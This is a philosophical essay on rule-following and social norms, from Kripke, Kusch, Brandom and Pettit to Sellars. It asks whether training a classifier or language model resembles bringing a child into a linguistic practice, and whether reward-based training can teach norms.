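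Kusch also criticises Brandom on objectivity, and his argument about running implies at least one point of conflict. Brandom allows a single scorekeeper to be right when everyone else is wrong. If what others will accept helps determine what a rule requires, it is harder to see what a lone dissenter could be right about. Suppose Kusch's wife and all their friends come to accept hangovers as an excuse, while he insists that the rule never allowed it. On Kusch's account, their practice has arguably changed the rule, whereas Brandom would let him still say that they are all misapplying it.

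### Pettit's hunters

Philip Pettit agrees that people learn to follow rules through social practices, but he thinks the rules often concern properties that exist independently of those practices. In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, he imagines creatures like us who don't yet follow rules and asks what would lead them to do so. He concentrates on properties they can recognise but can't define.

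Even a pigeon can learn to peck only at triangular doors. Pettit calls this sensitisation. It makes the bird respond the same way to many different triangular doors, but the bird doesn't think about triangularity and so can't try to judge correctly which doors are triangular.

To plan a joint hunt, the creatures must also be able to think about the kind of animal they want to hunt, and to assume that their partners have the same kind in mind. They might come to use a word for it, such as "tigroo". But if one hunter calls an animal a tigroo and another refuses to, nothing so far gives either of them a reason to think that someone has made a mistake. They may simply give up the hunt. *Pettit's Wittgenstein* describes each hunter as playing a private game of spotting tigroos that he "cannot lose".

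When one person teaches another to recognise a kind of animal, both assume that there is a single kind to recognise and that both are generally able to recognise it. So if they disagree about a particular animal, at least one of them must be wrong. Pettit suggests that they will look for something that has hindered one of them, such as distance or colour-blindness, and that the obvious way to find out which one is to ask others. Someone who differs from everyone else about a colour is more likely to have poor colour vision than to be the only person who sees it properly.

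According to Pettit, the majority's answer is normally evidence about the property, and people accept it to get the property right, not just to fit in. He allows an exception for pure convention, such as whether a telephone booth counts as a box. In time they can identify a hindrance to judgment without asking anyone else. For example, someone who knows that dusk makes colours hard to judge can doubt her own eyes at dusk even when she is alone.

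In most cases, nobody has to think about all this. Pettit compares the usual situation to that of a cowboy who lets the cattle find their own way but is ready to intervene if one strays. Someone who picks up a pepper from habit, taking it for a tomato, will start paying attention when she bites into it.

### A person isolated from birth

Suppose that a baby is the only survivor of a shipwreck, and somehow grows up alone on an island. Philosophers disagree about whether he could follow a rule, and about the easier case of an adult who is shipwrecked alone. Kusch sets out a scale of positions, including these:

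| What following a rule requires | Defended by | Isolated from birth | Shipwrecked as an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belonging now to a group whose other members follow the same rule | Kusch, David Bloor | No | Only if he still counts as a member |
| Having belonged to a group that followed some rule | Norman Malcolm, Meredith Williams | No | Yes |
| An actual group's judgement that he behaves as it does in following the same rule | Kripke | Yes, if a group judges so | Yes, if a group judges so |
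| An imaginable community that follows the rule | Christopher Peacocke | Yes | Yes |
| An actual group's judgement that his behaviour is like its own in following some rule | Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker | Yes, if a group judges so | Yes, if a group judges so |

Baker and Hacker imagine that the islander decorates his walls with a repeated pattern of a dash and three dots. He notices four dots in one place, looks annoyed, compares them with a master copy and rubs one out. He seems to be correcting a mistake. Williams replies that the same behaviour fits other stories. Perhaps the fourth dot was correct, and he rubbed it out to rebel against the pattern. But we can tell equally odd stories about people who live with others, as the sceptic did about addition. Williams's reply works only if living with others rules out such stories in some way that living alone can't.

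Michael Esfeld, whom Kusch quotes with approval, says that other people can disagree with someone now, put pressure on him and negotiate, whereas his past self can't respond. That difference is real, but things other than people can also frustrate someone's expectations. Grant Gillett imagines an islander who stores dried fruit in pots marked with red berry juice. A change in his brain alters how he sees red, and he thinks he has used up the fruit when he hasn't. Gillett suggests that the islander could find out something is wrong by looking at an animal's blood.

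Kusch replies that disappointment doesn't give the islander the idea of a mistake, because the islander would already need that idea to infer from the blood that his eyesight has changed. This is a fair objection, but a similar one applies to learning from people. A parent's frown is only unpleasant to a child who has no idea of a mistake. Anyone who thinks frowns can teach the idea but missing pots can't has to explain why.

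Kripke would let us say that the islander follows rules if he passes our usual tests. Kusch thinks this is incoherent, because our main test is to ask people to explain themselves, and we can't do that with him. On Brandom's account, the islander has nobody to keep score with. Pettit thinks it very unlikely that he would follow a rule but allows, in a footnote, that it is conceivable. The islander might notice that his responses vary, discover what interferes with them, and try to identify the pattern that appears when nothing interferes.

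Pettit's position handles the case best, since it allows for the evidence of the wall and the pots. But it implies that a community isn't strictly necessary for norms and is only the way people normally come to have them. Kusch can keep the strict requirement, but his view has a consequence that is harder to accept. Colin McGinn imagines that everyone else dies while you are asleep. On Kusch's strongest thesis, you would wake up unable to follow any rule, including the rule for adding, although nothing in your head had changed. Kusch answers that McGinn assumes that rule-following depends only on a person's mental states. This reply shows that the example isn't a proof, but it doesn't make the consequence easier to believe.

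The philosopher Leslie Stevenson doubts that our concepts determine what to say about creatures we have never met. If he is right, we can't use the case of the islander to decide between these theories, though the more ordinary case of the shipwrecked adult still counts against the strongest one.

### A whole community that miscounts

Suppose a village has 68 sacks of grain in one barn and 57 in another. Every child there learns sums from a table with an old copying error, so everyone says that 68 and 57 make 115 rather than 125. If a solitary person has no standard when whatever seems right to him is right, it isn't obvious that the village has one when its members' agreement is all that makes an answer right.

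Simon Blackburn and John McDowell press this objection, and Wright (1984) agrees that the community "ultimately fares no better" than a person with a private language. Blackburn adds that a community is also finite. Its members will only ever do a limited number of sums, so their agreement fits both addition and a function that matches addition except that it gives 5 for every pair of numbers too large for anyone to handle.

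Donna Summerfield replies that the objection treats the community as one large individual. For each villager there is still a difference between seeming right and being right, because a child who answers 120 will find that the others disagree. Kusch endorses this reply, but it explains only how any one villager can be wrong, not how they can all be wrong about 115, since nobody disagrees. If people can be corrected only by someone else's disagreement, Kusch has to accept that the villagers aren't mistaken, at least until someone objects.

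A whole community can be wrong about which mushrooms are poisonous, since agreement doesn't change a mushroom's chemistry. It is harder to say whether the village could be wrong about "plus", because the sceptic is asking what "plus" requires in the first place.

Kripke doesn't have to say that 115 is correct in the village. He can say that visitors from elsewhere may describe the villagers as adding but getting one sum wrong, since the villagers' other answers match the visitors' own. This allows for a mistake that people could detect by comparing answers, but he has little to say about one that everyone shares. If everyone on earth had learned from the same table and never checked it, nobody would have grounds for calling the answer wrong.

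Brandom's account does better, because the villagers do other things with numbers besides reciting the table. If they move all the sacks into one barn and count them, they will get 125. They are then committed to both 115 and 125, although nobody has disagreed. The first villager to notice can say that everyone takes the total to be 115 but that it is really 125. But she still makes this claim from her own perspective. Others may dispute it, perhaps by saying that she counted a sack twice, and Brandom offers no position outside everyone's perspective from which to decide who is right.

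Pettit also says that a whole generation can be wrong, if something hinders all of them and they discover it only later. He cites a suggestion that people have evolved greater sensitivity to violet, which would explain why the colour began to appear in paintings only in the 1860s. In the village, the faulty table is the hindrance. Asking more people won't reveal it. If three people judge independently and each has an 80 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. But if all three rely on the same table, their majority is no more reliable than any one of them.

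The drawback of Pettit's account is that people can't be wrong about a basic property if they are competent and nothing is hindering them, so he must find a hindrance behind every shared mistake. This is plausible for colours, where we can describe poor light or colour-blindness without deciding what colour the thing is. For addition, it is hard to say what makes someone competent except that she usually adds correctly, and the sceptic can ask what "correctly" means.

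### Who judges the judges

If a person has standards only because others judge her performances, then those judges need someone to judge them too. A teacher may mark a pupil's sum wrongly, so someone, such as an inspector, must be able to judge her marking. But the inspector may also be wrong. If the series of judges ends with someone nobody can correct, whatever seems right to him is right, and he is in the same position as the man with the diary. If it never ends, it seems that nobody is entitled to correct anyone.

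Kripke ends the regress with agreement. At some point the pupil, the teacher and the inspector all find it natural to say 125, and none of them has a further reason. This leaves their agreement unexplained and makes it hard to see why a dissenter ought to follow the others, rather than merely being outnumbered.

Kusch adopts an account of social rules that the philosopher Margaret Gilbert developed from the work of H. L. A. Hart. On this account, members of a group behave alike, regard departures as faults, criticise one another for them, and believe that each has a claim on the others to conform. The group needs no chief judge, because everyone may criticise everyone else. But the account relies on ideas that are already normative, such as "fault" and "claim", so it describes how a group maintains a rule without explaining how norms arose in the first place.

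Brandom's scorekeepers also judge one another. When Ana says that Ben is wrong, Ben or anyone else can assess her judgement, so nobody's judgement is final. But because treating someone as incorrect can itself be done correctly or incorrectly, critics have raised a dilemma. If the attitudes involved in treating people as correct or incorrect are just dispositions to praise and punish, Brandom seems to reduce norms to behaviour, and if they are already normative, his explanation seems circular. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, thinks a reading of Brandom's book can avoid both charges, but only by correcting Brandom's description of his own project. On the most natural version of that reading, Brandom escapes the regress of assessments by giving up on explaining norms in non-normative terms.

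Pettit hasn't given up that hope. His story starts from sensitised animals, which follow no rules. He wrote it partly because Alexander Miller worried that an earlier version might presuppose the rule-following it was meant to explain. The creatures also don't need a final judge. If a hunter doubts the majority's verdict about a tigroo, he can look for a hindrance that affects the majority, and others can question whether he has found one. In practice they stop when nobody has a reason to continue, and they may start again later.

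This avoids the regress without circularity if the first teachers could assume, before they followed any rules, that they and their pupils were aiming at the same kind of animal. Pettit says they need only be disposed to act as if they were, which seems possible. But his account mainly explains how creatures come to aim at something they can miss, and it is less clear that it explains why they ought to aim at it. A hunter who has lost interest in tigroos and calls every animal a tigroo for fun is making false statements, but the story gives him no reason to stop unless he wants to hunt with the others or has some other reason to tell them the truth.

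### Depending on others and having standards of one's own

All these philosophers hold that a person's standards depend on other people, but in different ways. Malcolm and Williams require only that she once belonged to a community, so her standards may depend on others only for their origin. Kusch holds that other people help to constitute the rule, and that she couldn't go on following it without them. Pettit's hunters need one another to aim at a property and to check their judgements, but their agreement doesn't make an animal a tigroo.

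The individual is still bound by the standard. If a shopkeeper charges for 135 sacks when he has delivered 125, the mistake is his, even though he learned arithmetic from his teachers and it depends on the agreement of his neighbours. The fourth premise of the argument about borrowed standards implies that a standard is someone else's if it depends on other people. On these views, that would mean nobody has any standards of their own.

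Being answerable to a standard doesn't make it one's own either. The examiner is answerable to her board's scheme but has no share in the authority over it. Brandom's scorekeepers, by contrast, assess the people who assess them, and Kusch's runner can argue with his wife about hangovers and sometimes win. The villager who counts the sacks learned both counting and the faulty table from her neighbours, but she can use counting to show them that the table is wrong, and they may then correct it.

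## Whether training resembles being brought up into a practice

When the villager was learning to count, her neighbours decided which of her answers were right, much as the forager decided which of his network's outputs were right. If his labels mean that the network's standard is borrowed, then her neighbours' corrections seem to mean that hers is borrowed too.

### The parity argument

This reply to the argument about borrowed standards applies when "depends on" in premise 4 refers to origin:

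1. People learn to count, speak and behave from parents and teachers, who decide which of their attempts are right.
2. If every standard that came from outside is borrowed, people's standards for counting, speaking and behaving are borrowed.
3. But at least some of those standards are people's own.

Therefore, a standard can come from outside without being borrowed.

The word "borrowed" was meant to distinguish the forager's network from the forager. It no longer does so if someone rejects step 3 and says that everyone borrows their standards from teachers who borrowed them in turn, because the word then applies to the forager too.

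The parity argument removes one reason for denying that a network has standards of its own, but it gives no reason to think that the network has them. A grandmother might teach both her grandson and her parrot to say "four" when she holds up four fingers. Although both learned from her, only the boy can go on to count the plates on the table. To establish that a network has its own standards, the argument's defender must show that training resembles upbringing in whatever makes a child's standards her own.

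### Sellars on trainers and trainees

A child can't learn her first language by obeying its rules, because she would already need a language to understand them. *Meaning as Functional Classification* (Sellars, 1974) solves this problem by distinguishing two kinds of rule. An ought-to-do is a rule about how someone should act, such as "correct the child when she calls the cat a dog". An ought-to-be is a rule about how things should be, such as that people should feel sorrow for the bereaved, although nobody can simply decide to feel it.

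For Sellars, when someone sees something red and spontaneously says "This is red," the remark can be correct or incorrect, but it isn't an action, because the speaker hasn't chosen to make it for some purpose. The rule for it is therefore an ought-to-be, which states how things should be, rather than an ought-to-do, which states what someone should do. Parents know that their child ought to respond to red things in this way, and they infer that they ought to do whatever will bring it about, such as praising her when she says "red" at the sight of a tomato. The child conforms to the ought-to-be because her parents obey the ought-to-do, and she doesn't need to grasp either rule.

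Sellars calls the result pattern-governed behaviour. The child's remarks fit a pattern because training strengthened her tendency to produce it and weakened her tendencies to depart from it, not because she intends to fit it. He compares this with the dances of bees, which natural selection shaped in a similar way. But nobody ever had a rule for the dances in mind, whereas the parents' grasp of the rule for "red" helps to explain what their child says.

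This describes the forager's network well. It ought to output "edible" for edible mushrooms and "poisonous" for poisonous ones, so he ought to label each photograph correctly. He mislabeled 30 of them, so the network fails to meet the ought-to-be. Its answer can therefore be incorrect without the network having done anything wrong, just as the child's remark can. The parity argument is sound for this stage of learning.

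The comparison with upbringing fits language models less neatly. During next-word training, no supervisor checks the model's uses of "red" against the rule for that word. The engineers want the model to predict text, and the text conforms to the rule because its writers once learned to speak. The rule helps to explain the model's usage, but only through people who followed it for their own purposes. In training from human feedback, annotators play a role more like a parent's, since they judge the model's answers with rules in mind.

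The child also learns more than the classifier does. Sellars thinks any language needs three kinds of pattern. Speakers respond to their surroundings with appropriate words, infer some sentences from others (for instance, "no non-mortals are men" from "all men are mortal"), and act on what they say, as when someone says "I will now raise my hand" and raises it. The classifier has only the first, because its output "edible" leads to no further conclusions or actions. A language model trained on text mainly acquires the connections between sentences, although images and tools can add something of the other two.

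In Sellars's account, the trainee gradually becomes able to train others. At first, people call the child's noises words only in anticipation of what she will be able to do. Later she can talk about what she and others say, criticise it, and train other speakers and even herself. Eventually she can formulate new standards and reshape the language with them. Sellars warns against thinking of these abilities as layers, with talk about things at the bottom and talk about words on top. A child who tells her brother "that's not a dog" may still be learning which animals are dogs. So the parity argument depends both on how closely the two methods of training resemble each other and on whether a trained system can do what the child increasingly does as she learns.

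### Differences between a pupil and a trained system

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, considers the ability to challenge a correction essential. He distinguishes acting in accordance with a norm (norm conformance) from treating the norm as a reason that people can give, ask for and dispute (norm participation). If someone says "There is a tiger", a companion might dispute whether the norm for "tiger" applies to this animal by replying that it must be a leopard, because it has spots instead of stripes. The companion might also dispute the norm's authority by asking "Says who?" A captioning program that outputs "tiger" for the right pictures conforms to the norm without disputing its application or its authority.

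Such disputes are part of ordinary speech. Schlangen cites a study in which about half of the attempts to speak by children between 12 and 18 months old led to a repair, meaning that someone dealt with a problem in what the child had said. Another study, covering several languages, found about one attempt at repair every 1.4 minutes of conversation. Occasionally a dispute reaches a court. In 1893 the US Supreme Court had to choose between two norms for classifying tomatoes, and it ruled that they were vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists class them as fruit.

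Training on labels doesn't allow this, because the weights move towards the label even when there is good evidence for a different answer. Schlangen criticises the "myth of the gold label", the assumption that a dataset contains the one correct answer for each example. For a category such as "weed" there may be no such answer. In slides on the same subject, Schlangen (2022) points out that even perfect accuracy would be measured against whatever a single dataset happens to encode, which answers the objection that a perfectly accurate system would have no need to argue.

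But an infant can't challenge a correction either, and a chatbot in use can do something like challenging one. If the forager insists that his favourite species is safe, a chatbot may disagree and point to the colour of the gills. When Schlangen wrote, GPT-3, asked which of two objects was green, answered with a stock sentence about green being refreshing. He suggested that a system would come closer to meaningful language use if it kept to a coherent set of norms, used them to explain itself and reacted to corrections. Current chatbots do a good deal of this, though not consistently. However, their objections affect their training only if people decide to act on them.

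A pupil can also use a norm she shares with her teacher to show that the teacher is wrong, as when she redoes a sum on her fingers. The classifier can only output a label that differs from its teacher's, and nothing in that label shows whether it is an objection or a mistake. A chatbot can give reasons the forager accepts, such as a passage in a field guide he owns. He can check the passage and change his mind without first deciding whether the chatbot understood it.

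Training and teaching also differ when the teacher doesn't give way. A pupil whose teacher insists that 7 × 8 is 54 may write 54 but still believe it is 56. Training on wrong labels directly changes the weights that produce the system's answers, so it may remove the disposition that would have supported an objection. This is partly a difference of degree, since enough drilling might convince the pupil too.

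Language models already correct others when they mark essays, find faults in programs and rate other models' answers during training. A model that rates answers by a written principle applies an ought-to-be to another system. But engineers decide whether to train that system and what to do with the ratings, so they still do most of the reasoning that Sellars assigns to the trainer. A model can also propose a new standard, such as a clearer definition of "threatening behaviour". Whether it is adopted depends on other people's agreement, as it does when a child suggests a new rule for a game, though the child can at least refuse to play by the old one.

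The clearest contrast is in who bears the consequences of a false claim. If Ben keeps guessing about mushrooms, Ana will stop taking his word for anything, and he may have to apologise to the people he made ill. If a chatbot makes the same false claim, its users may stop relying on it, and the company may pay compensation or retrain it. Schlangen concludes that organisations must take responsibility for the "commitments" of the systems they deploy, because the systems can't. Parents also pay for the windows their children break, but they usually hold the child partly responsible too, and more so as she grows up, which is one way she learns to be responsible.

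| | Child of about eight | Frozen classifier | Current language model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging a correction | Can ask why, or who says so | Can't | Can object and give reasons, but this doesn't alter its training unless people act on it |
| Showing that a teacher is wrong | Can appeal to a method they both accept | Can output a different answer, without grounds | Can cite grounds the teacher accepts, though unreliably |
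| Correcting others | Corrects other children and helps to make up rules | Can't | Corrects people's work and rates other models, mostly by standards people chose |
| Bearing consequences | Partly, and more each year | Doesn't | Its users and the company bear them |

The classifier resembles an infant who never gets past the start of her training. The language model is much harder to place, because it has many of a speaker's abilities but almost none of the responsibilities.

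### Whether language models take part in the practice

Gubelmann (2024) argues in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* that models can learn the norms of language from text alone. He starts from a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an intelligent octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the islanders. Bender and Koller claim that the other islander would discover the fraud when she asked how to fight off a bear with sticks, because the octopus has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks. Gubelmann replies that the octopus may only need to overhear different conversations. If it had also listened to two experts discussing how to fend off bears, it could have given her good advice.

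Bender and Koller assume that words get their meaning by corresponding to things. Gubelmann prefers the view, taken mainly from Brandom, that meaning comes from a community's norms for using words. People can make a claim with "this is a dog" but not with "tkr br drkg", because no practice gives the second string a use. Such norms leave patterns in what people write, and Gubelmann argues that a model can represent these patterns and infer the norms from them.

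Someone can infer a norm without being bound by it. An anthropologist can work out exactly how the people of a village greet one another without being obliged to greet any of them. Gubelmann leaves open whether language models can understand meaning. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) attribute to him the stronger claim that models engage in some norm-governed practices through human feedback and similar training. They reject this claim by distinguishing between participating in norms and being used within normative practices. For example, certain legal acts require a notary's stamp, but it is the notary who certifies them.

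Floridi and colleagues argue that a model doesn't understand a reward as a reason, can't consider whether to accept it, and bears no responsibility for its answers. They add that a model inherits a structure that people gave to their texts through perception, action and argument, but that "inheritance is not possession". Sellars's account makes the point about rewards less decisive, because an infant doesn't treat her parents' corrections as reasons either, yet those corrections help to make her a speaker. So the way a model responds to rewards during training can't by itself exclude it from the practice, since what it can do afterwards also matters.

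Floridi and colleagues also hold that participants need experience, mental states and conscious agency. If so, a model couldn't become a participant just by getting better at conversation. But this requirement is hard to reconcile with Brandom's account of reasons, which they use. Brandom explains believing something partly by the norms that apply to believers, so he can't easily say that a participant must have beliefs before those norms apply to it.

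Their formal test for a model's success refers to people from the start. For a question asked in situation h, they write P_AI(h) for the set of propositions that people read from the model's output, and P_human(h) for those that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable texts. The model succeeds if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

meaning that every proposition in the first set is also in the second. Otherwise, it hallucinates. If all reliable texts wrongly call a species edible, a model that repeats this passes the test. A model that outputs "poisonous" fails it, unless the texts contain some other evidence for that conclusion. Floridi and colleagues accept that success in this sense doesn't guarantee truth, and that a hallucination may happen to be true. The test measures whether human learning supports an answer, so it can't also show that human learning is the only standard that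 applies to the model.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that all the norms in an exchange between a person and a language model are on the person's side. Only people enforce correctness and are accountable, and an output counts as a reason or as evidence only if people treat it as one. More capable models wouldn't change this, because Fenoglio's criterion concerns a speaker's position, not her abilities. To undertake a commitment, she must belong to a practice in which others can challenge and sanction her, and in which she bears the consequences if they stop treating her as entitled to her claims. A ten-year-old who gave perfect legal advice still wouldn't be a lawyer, and testing her knowledge further wouldn't make her one. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems this kind of position.

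This explains why benchmark scores can't settle the matter, but it also makes standing depend heavily on what other people will grant. Some courts used to refuse the testimony of enslaved people, who nevertheless made claims, gave reasons and knew when their owners were lying. Fenoglio could answer that enslaved people held one another to account, so they had a position in a practice even when courts ignored it. That seems right, but it suggests that their standing already existed and the courts failed to recognise it. If so, an account of standing has to include something about the speakers that the courts should have recognised, and their abilities are an obvious candidate.

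*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines norms by patterns of sanctioning. A sanction is anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval. A behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite, and that pattern holds among strangers, not just within a family. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of the weight of precedent. Some norms are explicit, such as laws, while others are implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People enforce implicit norms without being able to state them exactly.

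By this definition, not every standard in a training set is a norm. The forager's labels express one man's opinions about mushrooms. But annotators pass on a norm if they mark down insulting answers because people generally disapprove of insults. The definition also allows a norm to apply to something that doesn't understand it. People scold a dog for jumping up at visitors without thinking the dog is a party to the rule. They can complain about a rude chatbot in the same way, so a chatbot may be subject to norms even if Fenoglio is right that it has no standing.

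Leibo and colleagues also describe how much models absorb from text. In 2016, AI safety researchers expected that engineers would struggle to specify the common sense a cleaning robot needs to throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones. A language model already treats a phone as more likely than a wrapper to belong to someone. But whether a model counts as a member of a community depends partly on whether people recognise it as one. Leibo and colleagues also say that people ultimately make all judgements about what is appropriate for AI, so on their account a model can learn much of what its community expects without helping to decide it.

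Comparing training to upbringing may be useful even if models never become members of a practice. In *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, Perez Escobar and Sarikaya (2024) argue that Wittgenstein's later work identifies what keeps people in agreement when they follow rules, and that engineers should attend to the same influences when they build large datasets and add fixed restrictions to models. As support, they argue that some successful safety techniques already fit their account. This is fairly weak evidence, because the same techniques may fit other philosophical accounts equally well. But the proposal requires only that similar influences could produce agreement in people and in models, whether or not the models hold anyone to a standard.

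### Norms taught as prices

Parents want a child to learn more than which acts get her into trouble. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that training by reward can't be relied on to teach more than that, because a reward can represent a norm only as a penalty to be weighed against other gains. Their example is a program that negotiates by email for its owner and must not disclose the private contents of his messages. A person who accepts this norm won't count a successful deal as any reason to disclose them, but she might still pass on a message that revealed a threat to someone's life. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, among others, Baum and colleagues say that the norm excludes certain reasons for disclosure but doesn't forbid it in all circumstances.

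A reward cannot express a norm that holds however much there is to gain by breaking it. Suppose a program earns 10 for closing a deal and loses 15 for disclosing a confidential message. If it can close the deal only by disclosing the message, disclosure earns −5, so the program does better by not disclosing. If the deal is worth 40, disclosure earns 25, so the program does better by disclosing. Raising the penalty to 100 only means that the deal has to be worth more than 100, whereas someone who holds confidentiality as a norm would not disclose the message for a deal of any size.

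Baum and colleagues also point out that training scores particular actions, while the norm covers a type of action. It forbids disclosure by forwarding, quoting or paraphrasing, and in ways that nobody has thought of yet. Some methods, such as Safe RLHF, try to keep the norm separate from the task. Safe RLHF sets a limit on harmful answers, but enforces it with a penalty that rises until the model stays within the limit on average, so gains on the task can still outweigh the norm. Baum and colleagues accept that a strict ranking, in which the norm always comes before the task, would prevent this. But the ranking would have to be the same in every context, whereas people prioritize different considerations in different situations.

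Explicit limits have their own drawback, which is that a system may push right up to them. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, give the example of a company whose profit is 3x and which the law requires to keep x at or below 10. The company earns the most it legally can when x is exactly 10. Linear problems like this one always have a best solution on the boundary of what the rules allow, if they have one at all, though more complicated problems may not. LaCroix and Bengio conclude that a system is more likely to behave morally if it learns from implicit pressures than if it works within a list of explicit rules. Baum and colleagues' argument complicates this, because a system may still treat a norm it learns implicitly through rewards as only a penalty to weigh against other gains.

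The parity argument suggests the reply that parents also use praise and punishment, yet many adults keep a confidence without considering what they could gain by breaking it. Perhaps children learn to disregard such gains in some other way, for instance when parents explain that a secret belongs to the friend who told it. Or perhaps rewards can produce something in the learner that isn't present in the rewards themselves. Baum and colleagues allow for this second possibility. Their claim is about what the training objective favours, and something like a constraint might emerge inside a network even though nothing in the objective selects for it. Their argument therefore gives good grounds for not expecting reward alone to teach a model to disregard such gains, but it doesn't prove that a model trained this way must weigh every norm against what it could gain by violating it.

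Baum and colleagues also make an exception for supervised fine-tuning, further training on demonstrations or on documents that explain the norms. This training doesn't penalize violations, so the argument about prices doesn't apply. It doesn't apply to the forager's network for the same reason. The network has nothing to gain from a wrong answer that could outweigh the loss, so the loss doesn't act as a price.

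Any finite set of demonstrations fits more than one rule. A thousand emails in which negotiators kept secrets, in deals worth no more than £50,000, fit the rule "never disclose a secret for gain", but also "disclose one only for more than £50,000". A document can state the first rule outright, which is closer to how a parent explains a norm. Whether the model follows the document when a deal is larger still has to be checked in each case.

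### When people learn from models

Standards may pass from systems to people as well as from people to systems, because people now read a great deal of text that models helped to write. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) collect several estimates in *Technohybridism*. Language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. By late that year, they had assisted with about 14 percent of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24 percent of the text in corporate ones. A study not yet published in a journal found that words typical of model output have become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT appeared, and that people pick up a chatbot's words after brief exposure.

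Even the vocabulary of obligation may be changing. According to *The Deontic Gap* (2026), models and people differ most in their use of "should", "have to", "had to" and contractions, which are typical of informal writing today. They differ less in their use of "need to" and "cannot", which are common in instructions. The paper suggests that models have learned how formal texts express obligation, and that later speakers may learn partly from the models. It doesn't establish that the difference affects how readers understand an instruction.

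Liapis and Panagopoulos distinguish a semantic regularity, which is a recurring pattern in how people use or interpret words, from a semantic norm, so a phrase can be common without yet being a norm. In the wider process, which they call "recursive semantic normalization", a model produces a formulation, people select it from the alternatives and reuse it, and institutions may then retain it, for example in a template. This doesn't require anyone to retrain a model on the results. They also insist on comparing any change with what would have happened without models, since a word may have been spreading already.

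Leibo and colleagues' definition helps identify when such a pattern becomes a norm. Suppose an office starts using a chatbot to draft its letters, and the drafts always open by thanking the recipient for their patience. As long as people merely leave the sentence in, the opening is a regularity. It becomes a norm if managers start sending back letters without it and strangers in other offices come to find such letters rude. As with the music service and its two-minute songs, it is people who treat the departure as a fault. Liapis and Panagopoulos likewise attribute no normative authority to the outputs themselves.

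These changes can also reach the labels. An annotator who has read thousands of chatbot answers may come to expect their style and mark down a plainer answer for lacking it. Her rating helps train the next model, so earlier models have some influence on its labels. If a colleague asks her what is wrong with the plainer answer, she may find she has no reason to give and change her rating, but the model in training will move towards whichever answer she picks.
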